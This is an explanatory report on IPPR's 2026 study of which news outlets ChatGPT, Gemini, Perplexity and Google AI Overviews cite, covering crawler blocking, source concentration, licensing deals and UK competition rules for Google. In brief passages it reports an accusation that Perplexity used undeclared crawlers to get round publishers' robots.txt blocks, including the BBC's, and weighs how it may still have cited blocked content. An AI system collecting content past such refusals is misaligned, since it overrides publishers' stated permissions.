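# IPPR's report on AI and news: "AI's got news for you"

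## What is the report, and what problem does it address?

*AI's got news for you: Can AI improve our information environment?* examines what happens to journalism, and to the public, when people get their news from an AI system instead of a newspaper, a broadcaster or a page of search results. Roa Powell and Carsten Jung wrote it for the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, which published it on 30 January 2026. For part of the report, IPPR ran a small test in October and November 2025, putting 100 news questions to four AI tools and recording which outlets the answers cited. The tools were ChatGPT, Google Gemini, Perplexity and Google AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google places above its ordinary search results. The rest of the report is an argument about policy, aimed at the British government.

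IPPR is a centre-left think tank. It is a charity independent of any party, but it calls its work "progressive" and has close ties to the Labour government that took office in 2024. In the report's press release, IPPR's *Revealed* (2026), it points to former staff in Downing Street, the cabinet and parliament. It also takes credit for ideas behind several flagship policies, including the National Wealth Fund, the state energy company GB Energy and NHS reforms. Its claim to be Britain's most influential think tank is self-promotion and should be treated with caution, but ministers are more likely to read a report from IPPR than one from most other bodies. The press release also includes a supportive statement from Owen Meredith, head of the News Media Association, a trade body for British publishers whose members stand to gain if AI companies have to pay for news.

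### How an AI tool answers a news question

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT what the chancellor announced this morning. The language model behind it has no information about this morning, because its developers finished building it weeks or months ago. So ChatGPT turns the question into one or more search queries and sends them to a search index, which returns a ranked list of pages. Software then fetches the text of some of those pages, or stored extracts from them, and adds it to the model's input along with the question. The model writes an answer from that material, and ChatGPT attaches links, either in the sentences or in a list at the end. Google's AI Overviews work in much the same way, except that the person typed an ordinary search and may not have wanted an AI answer.

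The links are only a rough guide to what the model used. Those at the foot of an answer may have contributed nothing to it, so IPPR counted only the links inside the text, as Tobitt (2026) reported in *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands* for the trade publication Press Gazette.

Grounding means fetching pages when a question comes in and basing the answer on them. Training happens earlier, when developers collect enormous amounts of text, including news articles, and use it to build or adjust the model. A trained model can therefore produce facts from the news without fetching any articles. Bridgman and Owen (2026), in *AI News Audit*, tested four major models on 2,267 real Canadian news stories with web search switched off, and all four showed extensive knowledge of the country's current events.

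The difference matters to publishers because grounding can produce a link that brings a reader to their site, while training gives the tool no page to link to. Publishers also can't easily undo training. If a newspaper blocks AI companies from its site today, that doesn't change the models they have already trained on its articles.

Both processes depend on crawlers, programs that visit web pages and copy them. A site's owner can state what crawlers may collect in a short text file, robots.txt, but a crawler's operator can ignore it. Some crawlers gather text for training and others fetch pages for answers. A newspaper could block the first kind and admit the second, but most large newspapers block both. Nielsen (2026), a media scholar, cites a count by the firm Buzzstream in which 79 per cent of top news sites blocked training crawlers and 71 per cent blocked those that fetch pages for answers.

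Blocking crawlers does not always work. The BBC uses robots.txt to refuse Perplexity's crawler, yet Perplexity's answers in the IPPR test often cited the BBC. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, has accused Perplexity of using undeclared crawlers to get round such blocks. According to Tobitt, Perplexity replied that it respects robots.txt and has changed its agreements with outside crawling firms so that they do too.

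When the report appeared, publishers could withhold their pages from Gemini and keep their place in Google Search. But they could not keep those pages out of AI Overviews without becoming less visible in search, which few publishers can accept.

The alternative to blocking is a licensing deal, in which the publisher permits certain uses of its work in return for payment. The Guardian's deal with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, covers short summaries and extracts of Guardian articles, with credit to the paper. Such deals are rare. Nielsen, relying on Cloudflare's figures, puts the number at about 50, while one international association of publishers has more than 3,000 member companies.

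### The argument

Powell and Jung call AI "a new front door" to the news. They open with their headline figure, that 24 per cent of people use AI every week to look for information. It comes from the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), a six-country survey by a journalism research centre at Oxford, and is already out of date. The figure was 11 per cent in 2024, and Simon, who co-wrote the newest edition of the survey, puts it at 38 per cent for 2026 in *AI is becoming an information gateway* (2026).

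Looking for information covers much more than following the news, though. People in these surveys mostly use AI to research a topic, ask for advice or settle a factual question. The share who use it for news weekly has risen from 6 per cent in 2025 to 9 per cent now. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports similar figures from a much larger survey of 48 markets, where 10 per cent of people use chatbots for news weekly, up from 7 per cent a year before, and 1 per cent call AI their main source. Weekly use was lower in Britain, the country IPPR is writing about, at 4 per cent, and had not changed in a year (Tobitt, *Publishing trends for 2026*, 2026).

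Ofcom's *One in five Brits using AI to keep up with news* (2026), a release published by the communications regulator in September, gives a much higher figure than the Reuters Institute's, with a fifth of British adults now using AI tools for news. A Chinese newspaper's account of the same research, Legal Daily's *英调查称约五分之一英国成年人使用AI获取新闻* (2026), adds that 21 per cent had done so in the past month and 13 per cent had used ChatGPT. Ofcom asked about any AI app or service over a month, whereas the Reuters Institute asked about chatbots over a week. These differences explain some of the fivefold gap, but perhaps not all of it. Most likely, many British adults have used AI for news at some point, but fairly few do so every week.

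The front-door claim is stronger for AI Overviews, because people see them without choosing to. Google said in July 2025 that the summaries had more than 2 billion users a month. Simon reports that 57 per cent of people in the nine countries of the latest Reuters Institute survey had seen or engaged with AI answers in a search engine in the past week. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 60 per cent of American adults read such summaries at least sometimes.

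These figures also call for some caution because they cover searches of every kind. According to the Reuters Institute, Google disables AI Overviews for certain news searches, particularly on breaking stories, and shows original reporting instead. In IPPR's own test, 61 of the 100 news questions produced an overview. For Britain, "front door" is therefore more a forecast than a description, though the trend in most other countries supports that forecast.

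An ordinary results page lets the reader pick from a list of headlines, but an AI tool narrows the selection before the reader sees anything. Powell and Jung argue that AI companies are therefore making "invisible editorial choices" about what the public gets to know. In their test, each tool relied heavily on a few outlets. The BBC did not appear at all in ChatGPT's or Gemini's answers, although BBC news reaches 80 per cent of British adults in a month, according to Ofcom.

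"Editorial" is a loaded word for some of this, because the BBC's absence from ChatGPT seems to follow from its own decision to block AI crawlers. IPPR acknowledges this when it blames "murky rules" for the result. But readers have no way of noticing the gap, whoever caused it. In Simon's figures, 72 per cent of people who had used AI for news trusted what they got, even though only 21 per cent of respondents said they use AI because its information is more reliable than what they find elsewhere. They mostly use it because it is quick and easy.

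Advertising and subscriptions pay for most reporting, and both depend on readers visiting the publisher's site. Fewer will visit if an AI answer satisfies them, and most publishers receive nothing from the AI company to make up for the loss. Powell and Jung say only that AI is "beginning to erode" the incentive to produce news. AI tools that ground their answers in news articles also depend on people continuing to write them.

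Nielsen also warns that public relations firms and others with a message to spread are working to make their pages easy for AI crawlers to collect, while publishers are blocking those crawlers. If that continues, AI answers about current events may rely more and more on material from people with something to promote. Nielsen does not think such material is always bad, or that journalism is always better. The concern is about incentives, because promoters pay to get into AI answers while publishers see no return from appearing in them.

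### The hopeful case

Powell and Jung think AI could ease some of journalism's older problems, and they do not oppose its use in news. *Could AI be a ‘force for good’ in local news?*, a commentary from the Public Interest News Foundation (a British charity that supports independent news), sets out their reasons. AI can summarise a long story, tailor it to a reader or turn it into audio or video and, unlike a printed article, it can answer follow-up questions. It could widen access for people who do not speak English, people with disabilities and places that get little local coverage. It could also save newsrooms time and, in the longer run, make it cheaper to enter journalism, so that new voices are heard.

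The ways people already use chatbots support part of this. In the Reuters Institute's data, 42 per cent of those who use them for news ask follow-up questions, the most common use. About a third ask for summaries, the top use in Britain, and 30 per cent want the news made easier to understand. A third give translation into their preferred language as a reason for using a chatbot. Converting between formats, however, is not among the top three uses in any country.

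The promise to underserved audiences looks weaker so far. Among the most intensive news consumers, 18 per cent use chatbots for news, compared with 7 per cent of people who look at the news once a day. The age figures are more encouraging, with 17 per cent of the youngest group using chatbots for news and 5 per cent of the oldest. At present AI mostly gives more news to people who already get plenty, though this may change because early users of a technology are seldom typical.

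The savings in newsrooms help the public only if publishers put the time into reporting, and Britain's struggling local papers might well keep the money instead. Audiences are also wary of AI-written news. In the Ofcom research, Legal Daily notes, 56 per cent of British adults said they trust it less than news from a human writer.

Finally, Powell and Jung argue that governments can still influence which of these futures arrives. They describe an "information emergency" of rising disinformation, record low trust in public institutions and poor media literacy, and conclude that the state has to give companies and publishers reasons to keep reliable information flowing. Jung complains that AI policy has mostly tried to speed up development when it should also steer it. The European think tank interface also argued, in an April 2026 policy brief, that the right policies can prevent the harms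 to news.

IPPR's *AI's got news for you* (2026) makes three groups of proposals. The first is for more reliable and transparent AI tools, with a standard "nutrition label" showing where an answer came from. The second is for a licensing market in which AI companies pay a wide range of publishers. The third is for new business models for news, including public money for an AI news service led by the BBC.

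## Which news outlets did the AI tools cite, and how reliable is the finding?

In IPPR's test, each AI tool cited one news outlet far more than any other: the Guardian for ChatGPT and Gemini, and the BBC for Perplexity and Google AI Overviews. The pattern is too strong to be chance, but the exact percentages are much less certain. The test also gives only limited evidence about why the tools favoured these outlets.

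### The test and its results

IPPR had Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, write 100 news queries instead of using questions from real users. The queries ranged from politics and current affairs to celebrities and sport. IPPR switched off all personalisation so that an account's history could not affect the sources. Only 61 queries produced an AI Overview, so there were 361 answers in total if the other three tools answered every query.

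Tobitt reported that IPPR found more than 2,500 in-text links in those answers, counting a repeated link once. News publishers made up 40 per cent of the sources and government websites 23 per cent. On average, each answer had about seven links, fewer than three of them to news publishers. IPPR's figures on concentration cover only the news links.

IPPR used two measures that are easy to confuse. An outlet's answer share is the percentage of a tool's answers that cite the outlet at least once. Its citation share is the percentage of the tool's links to news publishers that go to that outlet.

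| AI tool | Most-cited outlet | Answer share | Citation share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | The Guardian | 58% | 27% |
| Google Gemini | The Guardian | 53% | 37% |
| Google AI Overviews | BBC | 52.5% | 41% |
| Perplexity | BBC | 36% | 31% |

The Guardian appeared in slightly more of ChatGPT's answers than Gemini's but made up a smaller share of ChatGPT's links, probably because ChatGPT put more news links in each answer. The 52.5 per cent answer share for AI Overviews has a smaller base than the others, at 32 of 61 overviews.

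The report's headline figure of 34 per cent is the average of the four citation shares (27, 37, 41 and 31 per cent). It combines two outlets, but IPPR's list of key findings describes it as the share of "the single most-cited news source", as if one outlet supplied a third of all the news links. The BBC averages 18 per cent across the four tools because it had no links on two of them. The Guardian's average must also be below 34 per cent, because it trailed the BBC on the other two.

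After the Guardian, ChatGPT's main news sources were Reuters, the Independent and the Financial Times. Several of Britain's best-known outlets barely appeared. Of ChatGPT's 100 answers, four cited the Telegraph, three cited GB News, one cited the Sun and none cited the Daily Mail. IPPR headlined its press release with the claim that ChatGPT draws more on GB News, Al Jazeera and Marie Claire than on the BBC. The claim is true but flimsy, because ChatGPT never cited the BBC and a single link was enough to put any outlet ahead of it.

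### Why these outlets?

The BBC is almost certainly absent from ChatGPT's citations because it blocks ChatGPT from using its content. In a statement quoted in City AM's *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources*, OpenAI said that it respects the choice of publishers, such as BBC News, that do not want ChatGPT to use their content. The lack of BBC citations therefore doesn't show how ChatGPT would rank the BBC if it could use BBC content.

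Bridgman and Owen note that Google's AI Overviews run on the same underlying model as Gemini, though probably with different instructions and page retrieval. Yet the BBC ranked first in AI Overviews and did not appear in Gemini. Permission is the most likely reason for the difference, since publishers could withdraw freely from Gemini but not from AI Overviews.

Perplexity doesn't fit this explanation. The BBC blocks its crawler too, and in June 2025 threatened to sue it for using BBC content without permission. A few months later, the BBC was still Perplexity's top news source. IPPR's data don't show how that happened. Perplexity may have obtained the pages through outside crawling firms or undeclared crawlers. A link doesn't prove that it copied the full page, though, so it may instead have worked from extracts in a search index.

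The working paper *LLM gatekeepers* is better designed to study the effects of blocking. It combines monthly figures for the visitors each AI platform sends to a site with archived records of whether the site was blocking that platform's crawler. Researchers can then see how a site's traffic changes when it starts to block, whereas IPPR took a single snapshot.

The other suspected cause is licensing deals. The Guardian and the Financial Times, both among ChatGPT's top four news sources, license their journalism to OpenAI. IPPR comes close to alleging favouritism in its press release, which says that AI tools "pay for and prioritise some outlets". Elsewhere it warns only that smaller and local publishers could lose out if licensed publications turn out to get more prominence.

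One reason for doubt is that the Guardian's citation share was higher on Gemini than on ChatGPT. It is unclear whether the Guardian had a deal with Google at the time. Bridgman and Owen list Google among the companies that have signed deals with large American and British publishers, and the Guardian among the publishers, but they do not say which company signed with which publisher. OpenAI told City AM that it was the only major AI company with partnerships with leading UK publishers. If true, that would rule out a Google deal, but OpenAI made the claim in a press statement to promote itself.

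OpenAI has a partnership with News Corp, which owns the Sun, according to *Bis repetita*, a French article by Papaevangelou, Rebillard and Smyrnaios on publishers' dealings with technology companies. ChatGPT still cited the Sun in only one answer out of 100, so a deal with an outlet's parent company does not guarantee that ChatGPT will cite the outlet often.

AI models can evidently concentrate on one outlet without a licensing deal. When Bridgman and Owen tested models in Canada in February 2026, no Canadian news organisation had a licensing agreement comparable to the American and British ones, and several, including the public broadcaster CBC/Radio-Canada, were suing OpenAI. The models still mentioned CBC News far more than any other outlet.

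Still, OpenAI's deals may have some effect. The Guardian's agreement with OpenAI could be helping it on ChatGPT, while it leads on Gemini for other reasons, such as being a large outlet whose website is free to read. A deal gives an AI company both content and permission to use it, and permission alone would put the Guardian ahead of every publisher that blocks ChatGPT. To isolate the effect of a deal, researchers would have to compare the change in an outlet's answer share after it signed with the change for similar outlets that had not signed.

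OpenAI replied that ChatGPT draws on "a broad range of publicly available sources" relevant to the user's question and links directly to them. That is compatible with IPPR's result, because a tool can cite hundreds of sites and still cite the Guardian in most of its answers. In the remarks City AM quoted, OpenAI did not address whether its partners get preference.

### The charge of political bias

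The Guardian is on the left of British politics, while the Telegraph, GB News, the Sun and the Daily Mail are on the right. IPPR warned that uneven sourcing could amplify particular viewpoints without users knowing, though it did not accuse anyone of deliberate bias.

American conservatives had been making a stronger version of the complaint for some time. In October 2025 MRC Free Speech America (2025), a campaign group, repeated its charge that OpenAI had signed up far more left-leaning outlets than right-leaning ones. The group was criticising a study in which OpenAI claimed that its newest model was 30 per cent less politically biased than earlier ones, and that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's responses showed any sign of such bias. Neither organisation is neutral, and OpenAI was evaluating its own models.

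Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, offers better evidence, drawn from more than 366,000 citations in real use of AI search systems, 9 per cent of them to news sources. The news citations were concentrated in a small number of outlets and leaned markedly liberal, though the systems rarely cited outlets with low credibility. So the tilt in IPPR's results is probably not just an accident of its 100 questions. Yang also found that neither the politics nor the quality of the news sources significantly affected users' satisfaction, which suggests that customers will put little pressure on AI companies to change which outlets they cite.

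The tilt might have causes other than political bias. A system that favours outlets with a reputation for accuracy will tend to cite tabloids less, and Britain's biggest tabloids are mostly right-leaning. The Telegraph's paywall may also keep it out of some answers.

Left-leaning sources don't necessarily produce left-leaning answers. Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026) describes a June 2026 Washington Post analysis in which ChatGPT frequently presented left-leaning arguments, while Gemini overwhelmingly gave both sides. Yet in IPPR's test, the Guardian made up a larger share of Gemini's news links than of ChatGPT's. If links to the Guardian pushed answers to the left, Gemini should not have been the more balanced of the two. This is only a rough comparison, because the two tests were more than six months apart and measured different things.

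### How far to trust the percentages

With only 100 questions, chance alone can change the figures considerably. The Guardian appeared in 58 of ChatGPT's 100 answers. The standard error of a proportion *p* in a sample of size *n* is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, which here is the square root of 0.58 × 0.42/100, or about 4.9 percentage points. Doubling it gives the usual 95 per cent margin of about 10 points either way, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 48 to 68 per cent. The margin for the BBC in AI Overviews is nearly 13 points, because there were only 61 answers.

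The smallest figures are too uncertain to rank. An outlet that ChatGPT cites in 3 per cent of answers on average would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of not appearing in any of the 100 answers, so the difference between the Daily Mail's zero and GB News's three may be due to chance. But the gap between the Guardian's 58 and the Telegraph's 4 is far too big to be chance.

Claude wrote the 100 questions, but this arithmetic treats them as a random sample of what people ask about the news. Claude's questions are probably tidier than real ones and more likely to concern big national stories. People ask follow-up questions, get details wrong and want to know about their own town. If more of the questions had been about local news, the tools might have cited more local papers.

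The wording of a question also affects which sources the tools cite. Bridgman and Owen took 140 recent Canadian articles and asked about each in several ways, with web search switched on. When they asked a general question about the topic, ChatGPT linked to a Canadian news site 29 per cent of the time. When they named the outlet and asked for sources, the figure rose to 59 per cent.

*From Crisis to Renewal* (Interface, 2026) calls IPPR's test a "small-scale one-shot experiment". Roa Powell co-wrote both reports. The same question can bring up different links on another day, and IPPR warns that a tool's choice of sources can change overnight. IPPR's percentages cover a few weeks in autumn 2025 and are now more than a year old.

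Even an accurate count of links would be an imperfect measure of influence, because the linked outlet may not have done the reporting. In one of Bridgman and Owen's spot checks, Claude used facts from the Toronto Star's reporting on a cancelled condominium project but credited them to Toronto Life, a free magazine. Readers may also not notice where an answer came from. Across the four models in the Canadian test, 52 per cent of responses to general questions linked to a Canadian site, but only 28 per cent named a Canadian source in the text.

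News in a model's training data is even harder to trace. With web search off, 92 per cent of the responses that showed some knowledge of a Canadian story gave no source. Counting links would not show whether the Daily Mail's archive shaped ChatGPT's answers about British politics.

### Are AI tools more concentrated than older ways of getting news?

People have always had favourite news sources, so judging whether a third of the links going to one outlet is unusually high requires a benchmark. Nielsen, in *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated than other forms of access*, tried to find one using the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index (HHI), a common measure of market concentration. To calculate it, you square each outlet's percentage share and add up the results. The index is 10,000 if one outlet has everything and 1,000 if ten outlets have equal shares. Nielsen treats 2,000 as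 the threshold for a highly concentrated market.

Squaring the shares gives large outlets much more weight. The BBC's 41 per cent of news links in AI Overviews adds 1,681 points (41 × 41), while an outlet with 10 per cent would add only 100. The Guardian adds 1,369 points on Gemini and 729 on ChatGPT, and the BBC adds 961 on Perplexity.

Nielsen compared the shares of the top ten outlets on each AI tool, taken from IPPR's results, with figures that he and Richard Fletcher had calculated from British data for 2017. Those figures covered television viewing, newspaper circulation, and online news that people reached by going straight to a site they knew or through search, news aggregators and social media. The AI tools were far more concentrated than any of these. Going straight to a site had been the most concentrated of the online routes in 2017.

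He warns that the comparison is not like for like, because most of the 2017 data came from tracking what real people did online, while IPPR's came from prompts. The baseline is also old, and ordinary search may have become more concentrated since. Nielsen used IPPR's numbers, so their errors carry over into his result, and squaring magnifies them. If the BBC's true share in AI Overviews were 35 per cent instead of 41, its contribution would drop from 1,681 points to 1,225. A cleaner test would be to put the same questions into ordinary Google Search in the same week and count the outlets on the results page.

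IPPR's complaints that AI tools use too few outlets and that some of them leave out the BBC are also somewhat in tension. AI Overviews had the highest citation share for a single outlet, and that outlet was the BBC, the country's most popular news source. An agreement between the BBC and OpenAI would make ChatGPT's sources more like the British public's, but it might not make them more varied.

Other studies support the general finding of concentration, though few measure quite the same thing. Nielsen cites work on France by Nikos Smyrnaios and Olivier Koch, who used a somewhat different method and also got results of around 2,000. Interface cites a count by SE Ranking, a search-marketing company, in which ten news outlets received 80 per cent of all news mentions in AI Overviews.

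In Canada, the models that Bridgman and Owen tested with web search off named an outlet as the source of a claim 761 times, and 238 of those mentions (31 per cent) were of CBC News. The Globe and Mail came second with 93. The similarity to IPPR's 34 per cent is partly a coincidence, because one model, Grok, produced 95 per cent of the mentions, and it named outlets from its training data instead of linking to pages it had fetched. The models also recommended outlets for further reading, most often CBC News, usually when they could not answer. The Montreal Gazette received three of the 6,845 recommendations. The audit covered only prominent national stories and excluded AI Overviews.

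A newer German test is closer to IPPR's design. The think tank Agora put 675 prompts about current news to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Perplexity and AI Overviews and collected 4,811 citations, nearly twice as many as IPPR. *The new gatekeepers*, a summary by the communications agency Fink & Fuchs, says that a small number of publishers received most of the attention. But Agora's typical prompt asked for links, which most people don't do.

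*AI chatbots use different sources than Google search* (2025) summarises a study by Ruhr University Bochum and the Max Planck Institute, which found that AI systems often cite less-known websites and draw on a broader, less predictable range of sources than Google's ordinary search. This need not contradict IPPR's finding, because IPPR's citation shares exclude the 60 per cent of links that went to sites other than news publishers. If an answer cited an obscure charity, a government page and the Guardian, a count of all websites would include three sources, but IPPR's count would give the Guardian 100 per cent of the answer's news links.

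## Should AI companies have to pay for news?

Powell and Jung want AI companies to pay for the news they use, through deals that include both large and small publishers. Since their report appeared, the UK competition regulator has given publishers the right to keep their pages out of Google's AI answers, and Google has begun paying some of them. But nobody has required Google to pay, and publishers are mostly negotiating with it one at a time, nearly the opposite of what IPPR proposed.

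### How much traffic are publishers losing?

For two decades Google copied publishers' pages for free and sent readers back to them. An AI answer breaks this bargain if it leaves the reader with no reason to click. IPPR reports that Google users are "almost half as likely" to click on news links when an AI Overview is present, and that publishers predict a 43 per cent fall in traffic from search engines over three years.

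The first figure is a measurement, which Interface traces to a July 2025 Pew Research Center study. Interface describes it as a finding about search links in general, but IPPR's press release applied it to news links. People looking for news may behave differently. The overview also may not be responsible for the whole gap, because the searches that produce an overview differ from those that don't. For example, a question with a short factual answer may be more likely to trigger an overview and less likely to need a click.

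The second figure is a forecast by publishers, from a Reuters Institute report of January 2026. It is an informed guess, because publishers can see their own traffic data, but they also want regulators to act.

In IPPR's test, 61 of 100 news questions produced an overview. If real searches followed the same pattern and clicks halved whenever an overview appeared, total clicks would fall by roughly 30 per cent. Google launched the summaries in 2024, so some of that loss had already happened by January 2026, yet publishers were predicting a further fall of 43 per cent. They would be right only if overviews spread or improved a great deal, or if many people gave up ordinary search for chatbots. Either could happen, but Pew did not measure these changes.

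Other evidence also suggests a loss but doesn't establish its size. The Reuters Institute cites American data from the analytics firm Similarweb showing that, in the year after the launch, more searches ended without a click and news publishers got less search traffic. A group of news outlets told the regulator that overviews had cut their click-through rates by 89 per cent, which looks like a worst case from an interested party.

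In its submissions to the regulator, Google warned of "free-riding" by publishers who would appear in AI answers to keep their traffic but refuse to let Google train on their work, even though training makes the answers possible. It also argued that publishers already had enough data to judge the visits it sends them. The regulator disagreed, and Google must now tell publishers how often its AI features show their pages and how often people click. Google can still combine the figures for AI Overviews with those for AI Mode, its conversational form of search.

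### What IPPR proposes

The proposal is to leave copyright law as it is, use competition rules to get Google to negotiate, license news collectively, and set up a taskforce so that small and local publishers are included.

Copyright matters because a publisher can't easily sell something that the law lets the buyer take for free. The government had favoured a text and data mining exception, which would have let AI developers copy works for training without a licence unless the owner opted out. Owen Meredith of the News Media Association responded to IPPR's report by demanding that ministers rule out any new exception. On 18 March 2026 the government dropped its preference for one, which was less than Meredith had asked for. In June the competition regulator still described the government's work on creators' control as ongoing.

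Leaving the law alone does not by itself ensure that publishers are paid, because Google disputes what the law requires. Digiday's *Google has drawn its AI payment lines* describes evidence to the UK parliament from Roxanne Carter, Google's head of public policy for copyright. She argued that training on pages without a paywall is statistical analysis and needs no licence. Google would pay for controlled access to material such as archives and data feeds. She gave no clear answer on whether publishers could leave AI Overviews and still benefit from search. Google later softened its tone a little. *Google accepts need for 'new value exchange' with publishers* (Brooker, 2026) reports that a June policy paper from the company still defended free training on public web pages but said Google was testing partnerships with sites that make AI answers fresher and more factual.

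The second part of the proposal relies on the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK competition regulator. In October 2025 the CMA gave Google "strategic market status" in general search, a designation for firms with substantial and entrenched power in a digital market. This lets the CMA impose conduct requirements, which are binding rules written for Google alone. Imposing them is quicker than going to court, but they don't cover OpenAI, Perplexity or any other AI company. Against those companies, publishers have only copyright law and the ability to block crawlers.

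Under collective licensing, one body grants permission on behalf of many publishers, negotiates the price and shares out the money. AI companies avoid thousands of separate contracts, and local papers are included in deals that nobody would bother to negotiate with them individually. Rival publishers would first have to agree on terms, a job IPPR gives to its taskforce. The Public Interest News Foundation describes the taskforce as having an independent expert as chair and members from broadcasting, print and local news.

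Their hardest task would probably be choosing a formula for dividing the money. ProRata, an AI search company, gives publishers half its advertising revenue and divides it according to how much each one contributed to an answer. If British AI companies also paid by use, which seems fair, the money would be as concentrated as the citations. The Guardian received 37 per cent of Gemini's news links in IPPR's test, and a local paper with no links would get nothing. Paying by the number of reporters employed would spread the money more widely, though AI companies would object to paying for work they don't use. IPPR wants a licensing market that supports "a plural news ecosystem", and collective licensing would do that only if the formula deliberately favoured small outlets.

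### Why the right to refuse matters

The price in any negotiation depends on what each side loses if there is no deal. Until this year, publishers could stay out of AI Overviews only by leaving Google Search or adding a tag to their articles that stops Google from showing extracts. Either would have lost them much of their traffic from Google. In 2019 a senior Google executive warned that reducing results to the title, address and thumbnail would cut clicks by 45 per cent. Google would have lost only one source among many, so it had little reason to pay for articles that publishers could not realistically withhold.

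The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), imposed on 3 June, requires Google to let publishers withhold pages from its AI search features and its other AI products, for both training and grounding. Google may not demote a site in ordinary search results in the UK for refusing, or do so elsewhere in retaliation. It must also credit the pages it uses clearly and accurately, and give readers a way to reach them. The rule protects publishers based in any country, but only where Google shows answers to people in the UK. *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google plans to offer the controls worldwide.

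Publishers will be able to withhold individual pages, so a newspaper could hold back its investigations and leave its recipes in. Google objected that it would have to crawl sites constantly, but the CMA saw no evidence for that. Publishers did not get everything they wanted, however. Google doesn't have to remove articles that its models have already been trained on, and it can still use withheld articles if they turn up in open-source datasets. The CMA also didn't require separate controls for each use or each AI feature, which many publishers had wanted so that they could bargain over them one at a time.

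A publisher that refuses alone still has little bargaining power. Suppose the Telegraph withdraws its report on the budget from Google's AI overviews. Google can write an overview from Reuters, the Independent and the Treasury's website, and a reader who is satisfied with that won't click on the Telegraph's link further down the page. The Telegraph loses its link in the overview without winning back any of the readers it had lost. If every British newspaper withdrew, the overview would be much worse, or Google might not show one. An exclusive story gives a single publisher more power, but only until its rivals report the same facts.

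Some respondents told the CMA that publishers might therefore feel unable to opt out in practice. Todd Davies and Spencer Cohen pointed to Europe, where a copyright directive had already given publishers the right to refuse or demand a fee. They said Google's superior bargaining power had undermined it. They proposed mandatory licensing instead.

The CMA has moved only slightly towards requiring payment. When it proposed the rules in January, it put off any work on making Google negotiate on fair and reasonable terms, and Interface's brief criticised the delay. In their responses to the proposal, the publisher DMG Media and the consumer group Which? pressed for faster action. The CMA's June decision again set no payment terms, but said it would "if needed" bring forward measures to ensure "a fair exchange of value" between Google and publishers. The CMA gave no date and did not define "if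 needed". Its *Google's general search services* (2026), a consultation opened in September, dealt with user choice rather than payment.

Most of the duties took effect after six months, at the beginning of December 2026, although the CMA had announced that Google would have nine months to make all the changes. Only the page-level controls have until March 2027, and it is too early to know how many publishers will use them. The European Commission is examining payment more directly in an antitrust investigation it opened in December 2025, but complex cases of this kind can take up to five years.

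### Google's deals and the publishers' coalition

Google has made deals with some news publishers without waiting for regulators. In *The prisoner's dilemma*, Ponsford (2026) reported for Press Gazette that Google was offering most major UK news publishers confidential deals covering AI training, grounding and AI Mode. The Guardian and the Financial Times had signed by August, for single-figure millions a year. The deals last two years, bar the publisher from suing and are take-it-or-leave-it. Much of this comes from unnamed sources, some with an interest in the outcome, and Google did not confirm the terms. It said that its News AI programme pays for "enhanced content rights" and special delivery of content, and includes more than 200 publications worldwide.

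If the report is right, Google is now paying for a package that includes training, which Carter had said needed no licence. Publishers could take that as a concession, but because Google buys everything together, the deals set no price for training that another publisher could quote in a negotiation or in court. Jason Kint, who heads an American trade body for online publishers, thinks this is deliberate.

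Ponsford's title comes from a source who compared the publishers' position to the prisoner's dilemma, a problem in game theory. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that two rival papers would get £6 million each if both held out for a joint deal, and £2 million each if both signed separately. If only one signed, it would get £8 million and the other would get nothing. Whatever its rival does, each paper gets £2 million more by signing. So both sign, and each ends up with £2 million instead of the £6 million it would have got if both had held out.

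This also creates a problem for the CMA, which plans to monitor deals between Google and publishers as a sign of stronger incentives to pay. A publisher might sign because it can now refuse, or because its competitors have signed and it is afraid of being left out. Counting deals would not distinguish between these reasons. The CMA would need to see the prices and whether publishers changed any of the terms.

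The Guardian, Financial Times, Telegraph, BBC and Sky News launched a joint organisation, the Standards for Publisher Usage Rights coalition (SPUR), in February 2026. More than 40 new members had joined by October, including the New York Times and the Economist, as Tobitt reported in *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR* (2026). The coalition is developing common technical standards and a licensing framework. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, it also aims to reduce "friction" in licensing deals. That could help small publishers, which can't afford to write their own contracts.

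But SPUR does not negotiate for its members, who can still make their own deals. Ponsford names two papers that have signed with Google, the Guardian and the Financial Times, and both are founders of SPUR. Madhav Chinnappa, who used to manage Google's partnerships with publishers, argues that individual and collective deals can coexist. In principle they can, if the individual deals expire before the collective one begins. Until then, each large publisher that signs weakens the threat of a joint refusal, and a promise not to sue removes another source of pressure. Google's deals therefore probably undercut collective bargaining for the next two years, while SPUR is still preparing for it.

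Denmark has gone much further. Almost its whole news industry, including the public broadcaster, has negotiated through one body since 2021, and no Danish publisher has signed its own deal with OpenAI. The group has interim agreements with Google and other search engines for the extracts they display, though it is still arguing with Google about the price. Most of the large AI companies have refused to pay, and in February 2026 the group announced that it was suing OpenAI. In the terms of the prisoner's dilemma, the Danes held out together, but the £6 million was not on offer. British publishers have a bigger market behind them, but Denmark's experience suggests that collective licensing needs legal force as well as unity. IPPR does talk of "requiring" fair payment, but the British authorities have not taken up that part of its plan.

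### Objections to payment

Licensing may strengthen large outlets. Chinnappa says OpenAI tends to sign one deal per country, usually with the largest publisher, and in Britain Google has first paid well-known national titles. Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026) warns that the deal structures and prices being set now will be hard to change. IPPR proposes to address this through the taskforce and a collective licence, but the taskforce would have much less influence if it reported after Google's deals had become the norm. A private alternative, the RSL Collective, offers AI companies one licence for all its members' work. It had signed up about 1,500 media organisations by spring 2026, but its licence was not yet active.

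Powell and Jung concede that payments could make publishers dependent on technology companies. Google News Showcase is already an example. The programme paid national publishers and the larger regional groups more than £1 million a year each to appear in a section of Google News. Kint points out that publishers have built this money into their annual budgets, so a publisher that turns down the new AI deal and loses its Showcase income may have to lay off journalists. Google denies that it is abandoning Showcase and says it still renews those agreements.

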